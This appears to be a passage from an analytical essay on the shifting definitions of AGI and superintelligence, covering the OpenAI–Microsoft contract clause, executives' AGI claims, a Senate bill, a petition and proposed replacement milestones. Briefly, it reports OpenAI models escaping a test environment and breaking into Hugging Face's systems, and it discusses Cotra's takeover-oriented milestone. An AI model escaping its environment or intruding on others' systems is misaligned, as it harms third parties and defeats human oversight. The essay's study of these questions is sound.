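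The companies later tried defining AGI with a number. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about a 2023 agreement. The agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

That profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures a company's business results rather than its system's abilities. Suppose a system can do work worth $500 billion a year. If OpenAI had no competitors and kept a fifth of that as profit, the system would reach the threshold in a year. If three rivals sold equally good systems, prices might fall so far that it never reached the threshold, so the same system would be AGI in one market but not in the other.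 A very good program for selling advertisements might also qualify without being general.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give a standard for them to apply. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But a verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

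In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but did not include the definition. The terms announced two months later no longer mentioned AGI. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

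The new terms are much harder to dispute because they depend on a date, 2032. They also spare the courts from having to define AGI, which Interconnects had expected a judge or jury to end up doing. But the companies gave up the original safeguard. If OpenAI built a superintelligence in 2029, Microsoft would have the same right to use it as it has to use OpenAI's less capable models.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

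Brockman made his announcement at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, about four months after the clause ended. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to a report quoted by Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and explained that the term no longer had any contractual effect.

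*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He cited Astra's skill at using a computer as a sign that the AGI era had begun. This gradual account may well describe how AI has developed, but it also makes his announcement almost impossible to refute, because an era that begins gradually has no threshold to test for.

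Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on social media that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) notes that he had already said so in March, citing the popularity of an AI agent called OpenClaw. He thought then that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. He has also called the milestone senseless because, he said, AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. But a system that is "general" only for certain tasks isn't general in any sense researchers have proposed. Forrester points out that Huang never defined AGI.

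Altman has been more doubtful about the word. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. A year later he said on a podcast that it was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that declaring AGI would have no significance, Information Age reports. Yet on the same podcast he suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He also told customers that he expected Astra to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Huxiu reports that he predicted OpenAI would have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would be willing to call AGI.

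Toby Walsh agrees with Altman about the marketing, but told Information Age that the term is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. A reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in the comments that a company that announced AGI would lose its investors, because they are paying for the promise of it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a company could raise even more by announcing AGI and then asking for the money to automate the whole economy. A small company's announcement might also force larger ones to make their own to avoid looking behind.

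Both incentives seem real, and an informal welcome to an "era" suits a company that has both, because it sounds like success without committing anyone to a result that others could check. That doesn't show why Brockman said it, and he may simply have meant it. Huxiu reports that the clause ended in April and the announcement came in September, but doesn't infer a motive. The order does show that the announcement carried much less risk for him than it would have before the clause ended. Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, whose verdict could have ended the revenue payments.

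### A bill and a petition

Laws and campaigns use "superintelligence" more than "AGI", and two American texts from the autumn of 2025 define it very differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems before companies deployed them. The bill counts an AI as superintelligent if it has three features, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

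- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The second feature is closer to most definitions of AGI than to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It does not require the system to be ahead of people, and it leaves open which people the system is compared with.

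A present system could arguably meet all three conditions. The best agents finish some software projects that take people a week, although the AI that ran a shop in San Francisco managed it poorly. They match the typical adult on many cognitive tasks, but professionals on fewer than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the words "potentially" and "plausibly" mean that a possibility is enough. Axios reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It also reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. A cautious official could reasonably conclude from these events that an AI could plausibly rewrite itself to escape control, although neither event involved an AI doing so.

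The other text is the Superintelligence Statement, a petition organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No current system meets this definition. Even in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, nobody has shown that it explains results better than people do.

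| Text | What it requires | Would a system of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft's contract, 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not on the evidence so far |
| Their reported agreement of 2023 | Can generate about $100 billion in profits | Depends on the market as well as the system |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Matches humans in most domains, works alone for long periods, and might evade control by changing itself | Arguably |
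| Superintelligence Statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |

Both definitions are poorly suited to their purposes. The bill's definition is so broad that officials and companies could argue for years about whether existing products meet it. The petition's definition is clear when applied to today's systems but hard to use in a ban on *development*, which has to apply before the system exists. A company could truthfully say it was building an AI far better than everyone at 80% of cognitive tasks and mediocre at the rest. That system would not be a superintelligence under the petition's wording, but it might be just as dangerous, and one more round of training might remove its weaknesses.

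### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The article also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that whenever machines master something that seemed uniquely human, we decide it was only a mechanical skill. People treated chess as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The Turing test was the most famous measure of machine intelligence for decades, but few people paid attention when GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025.

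The critics answer that the old tests were poor proxies. In people, skill at chess comes with many other abilities, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can have it without them. Someone in 1995 who had a long, fluent conversation with a machine would probably have assumed that it would remember the conversation the following week, so their verdict would have depended partly on abilities they hadn't checked.

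Both sides are right about some cases. It helps to ask what a system that passed the old test still cannot do. Walsh told Information Age, "I'd eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This challenge is fair because Walsh could lose it. If testers searched hard for a year and found nothing, that would be strong evidence for Astra's generality. Critics who reject every result but cannot name a missing ability deserve the accusation much more than he does.

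Standards can also drop. Musser writes that the field used to respond to each advance in AI by redrawing the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart, whereas the leading AI companies have been trying to collapse the distinction. Sometimes a standard changes unintentionally. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Forlini's article gives OpenAI's definition as performing *all* such work as well as or better than humans, and Fortune's 2025 article gives it as performing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as or better than humans. Forlini's version is harder to meet than the charter's in that it covers more work, Fortune's leaves out plumbing and nursing, and both require AI only to match humans.

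Writing the standard down in advance prevents this. Forrester, which accuses critics of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, so it can't have invented them to fit the model. But a standard set in advance can still be too low, and few others would call a system general for reaching the narrow first stage of Forrester's scale.

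Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a more charitable explanation of the dispute. He compares approaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away but blurs as you get close. A driver leaving New York needs to know only that the Bay Area is to the west. One who is almost there has to know whether to turn off for Oakland or San Jose, about 40 miles apart. Similarly, nobody in 2005 needed to decide whether AGI meant matching a median adult or the best expert, because no machine was near either.

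The comparison explains how people who once seemed to agree can now disagree without anyone having been dishonest. It fits less well in that drivers in Oakland and San Jose would agree that they had both reached the Bay Area, whereas people looking at the same AI system disagree about whether it has reached AGI at all. Two companies that make payments depend on reaching AGI should still agree on a precise definition in advance.

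### Dropping the term

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" has lost most of its use. She compares it to a fuzzy cloud, which has a recognisable shape from a distance but no visible edge from inside, and she would rather watch for more specific changes in what AI can do. She hopes "superintelligence" will remain useful, since it still refers to something far away.

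That hope may not last. One reader of Toner replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence had already begun to appear. The use of "weak ASI" for present systems supports this claim, as does the bill, which defines an AI as superintelligent even if it only matches people. Another reader suggested replacing the term with three scales: the range of tasks a system can handle, how well it does them, and how independently it acts. With three levels on each scale, a system could fall into any of 27 categories. This would separate many existing definitions, but a system brilliant at mathematics and poor at running a shop would belong in several categories at once.

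"AGI" is still a useful word because people can use it to discuss AI that could do most of what we can do, and what might follow, without first agreeing on a list of tests. Without it they would need another short name for the same idea, and the meaning of that name could become vague too. According to Huxiu, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, already says "powerful AI" instead because he thinks "AGI" sounds like science fiction. He describes powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, which is more vivid but no easier to test. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, but they don't specify how fast an AI must learn to meet it.

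Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have moved to a narrower goal. The Decoder reports that they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. A job is a more concrete goal than general intelligence, but they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, so the company would again choose the standard after seeing the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger objection in their essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that no threshold of ability will suddenly transform the economy, so businesses and governments could not work out what to do from the fact that AGI had been reached. New technology spreads slowly, as organisations learn to use it and change how they work. They add that the human standard keeps changing, because people use AI too. In their view, the right comparison is between an AI working alone and a person working with one, never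 between an AI and a person without one.

This advice is useful to a hospital or a school, which needs to know whether a system reads scans or marks essays reliably and has little reason to care whether anyone calls it AGI. It is less reassuring about the long run, because in chess, human help eventually stopped improving the programs' play.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers also objected that AI would have sudden effects once it crossed one threshold, becoming as good as its makers at building AI. If that reader is right, a government that ignored all thresholds might miss the most important one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI research is only one occupation, and that better AI would still spread slowly through the others. But slow adoption by hospitals would not slow down a company using its own AI to build the next one.

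### A milestone the word can't blur

Ajeya Cotra would keep milestones but choose clearer ones. Her proposal in Planned Obsolescence grew out of her dispute with Dean Ball about whether Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. She thought it was not, because it could not do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as managing a vending machine at a profit. She blamed weak on-the-job learning and long-term memory, and did not think a better harness would fix the problem. But she found the argument about the term AGI fairly uninteresting, since Opus 4.5 was certainly "pretty general and pretty intelligent".

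Cotra proposed watching instead for a *self-sufficient AI population*, a set of AI systems, with all the machinery they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to run robots to repair power stations and the buildings that house their chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch new chips. Present systems are far from this. In January 2026, she thought it might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

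The milestone suits her purpose of judging whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would also destroy itself. The milestone also exposes disagreements that the term "AGI" hides. Two people may both say that AGI is here while one expects AI to manage without humans by 2036 and the other thinks the idea is absurd.

For most other purposes, the milestone comes too late. AI could replace millions of office workers, or help someone build a weapon, while people were still repairing all the power stations. Cotra herself points out that AIs could take over while they still depended on people for physical work, so governments could not safely wait for the milestone before acting. Nobody could test directly whether AI had reached it, and she expects a period in which a few people remain in the supply chain and no one knows whether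 they are essential.

The milestone also doesn't measure intelligence alone. A system that could prove any theorem would fail to meet it without enough robots, while bacteria have been self-sufficient for billions of years. Cotra accepts the dependence on robots and factories. She expects companies to automate their supply chains as soon as AI can do the work. She says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future, which a good milestone should bring out.

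### Auditing whoever sets the standard

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, thinks we should also ask who has the authority to set a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a procedure for this. The first step is to score a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a claim. The second is to ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may change the definition later.

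Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on levels of ability, psychological profiles or learning. The economic definitions left the claim undecided without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

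Applied to the Microsoft contract, the audit questions are revealing:

| Question | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | OpenAI, in its charter; the companies reportedly added a profit threshold in 2023 | The companies did not publish the wording |
| Who gained if the answer was yes? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who certified it? | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to the panel |
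| Could outsiders verify it? | No | Only the panel |
| Who could change it? | The two companies | The two companies |

The panel improved two of the five answers, but the public still had no say in any of them. That may be acceptable in a private contract, but it would be much less so if a government copied the definition into law, because a company's wording would then help decide which rules applied to its own products. Aguilera Briones wants countries that import AI to be able to challenge such definitions, certify systems themselves and revise the threshold. The paper calls this *definitional sovereignty*.

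An audit is slower than an announcement, and it needs officials who understand the technology and do not depend on the companies for their information. An audit also cannot establish how good an AI has to be. An independent panel could spend months on the words "most economically valuable work" and still be evenly divided over what they mean. Auditors might also disagree about the scores. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions and ran the demonstration alone, and says that others need to apply the procedure independently before anyone can treat it as validated.
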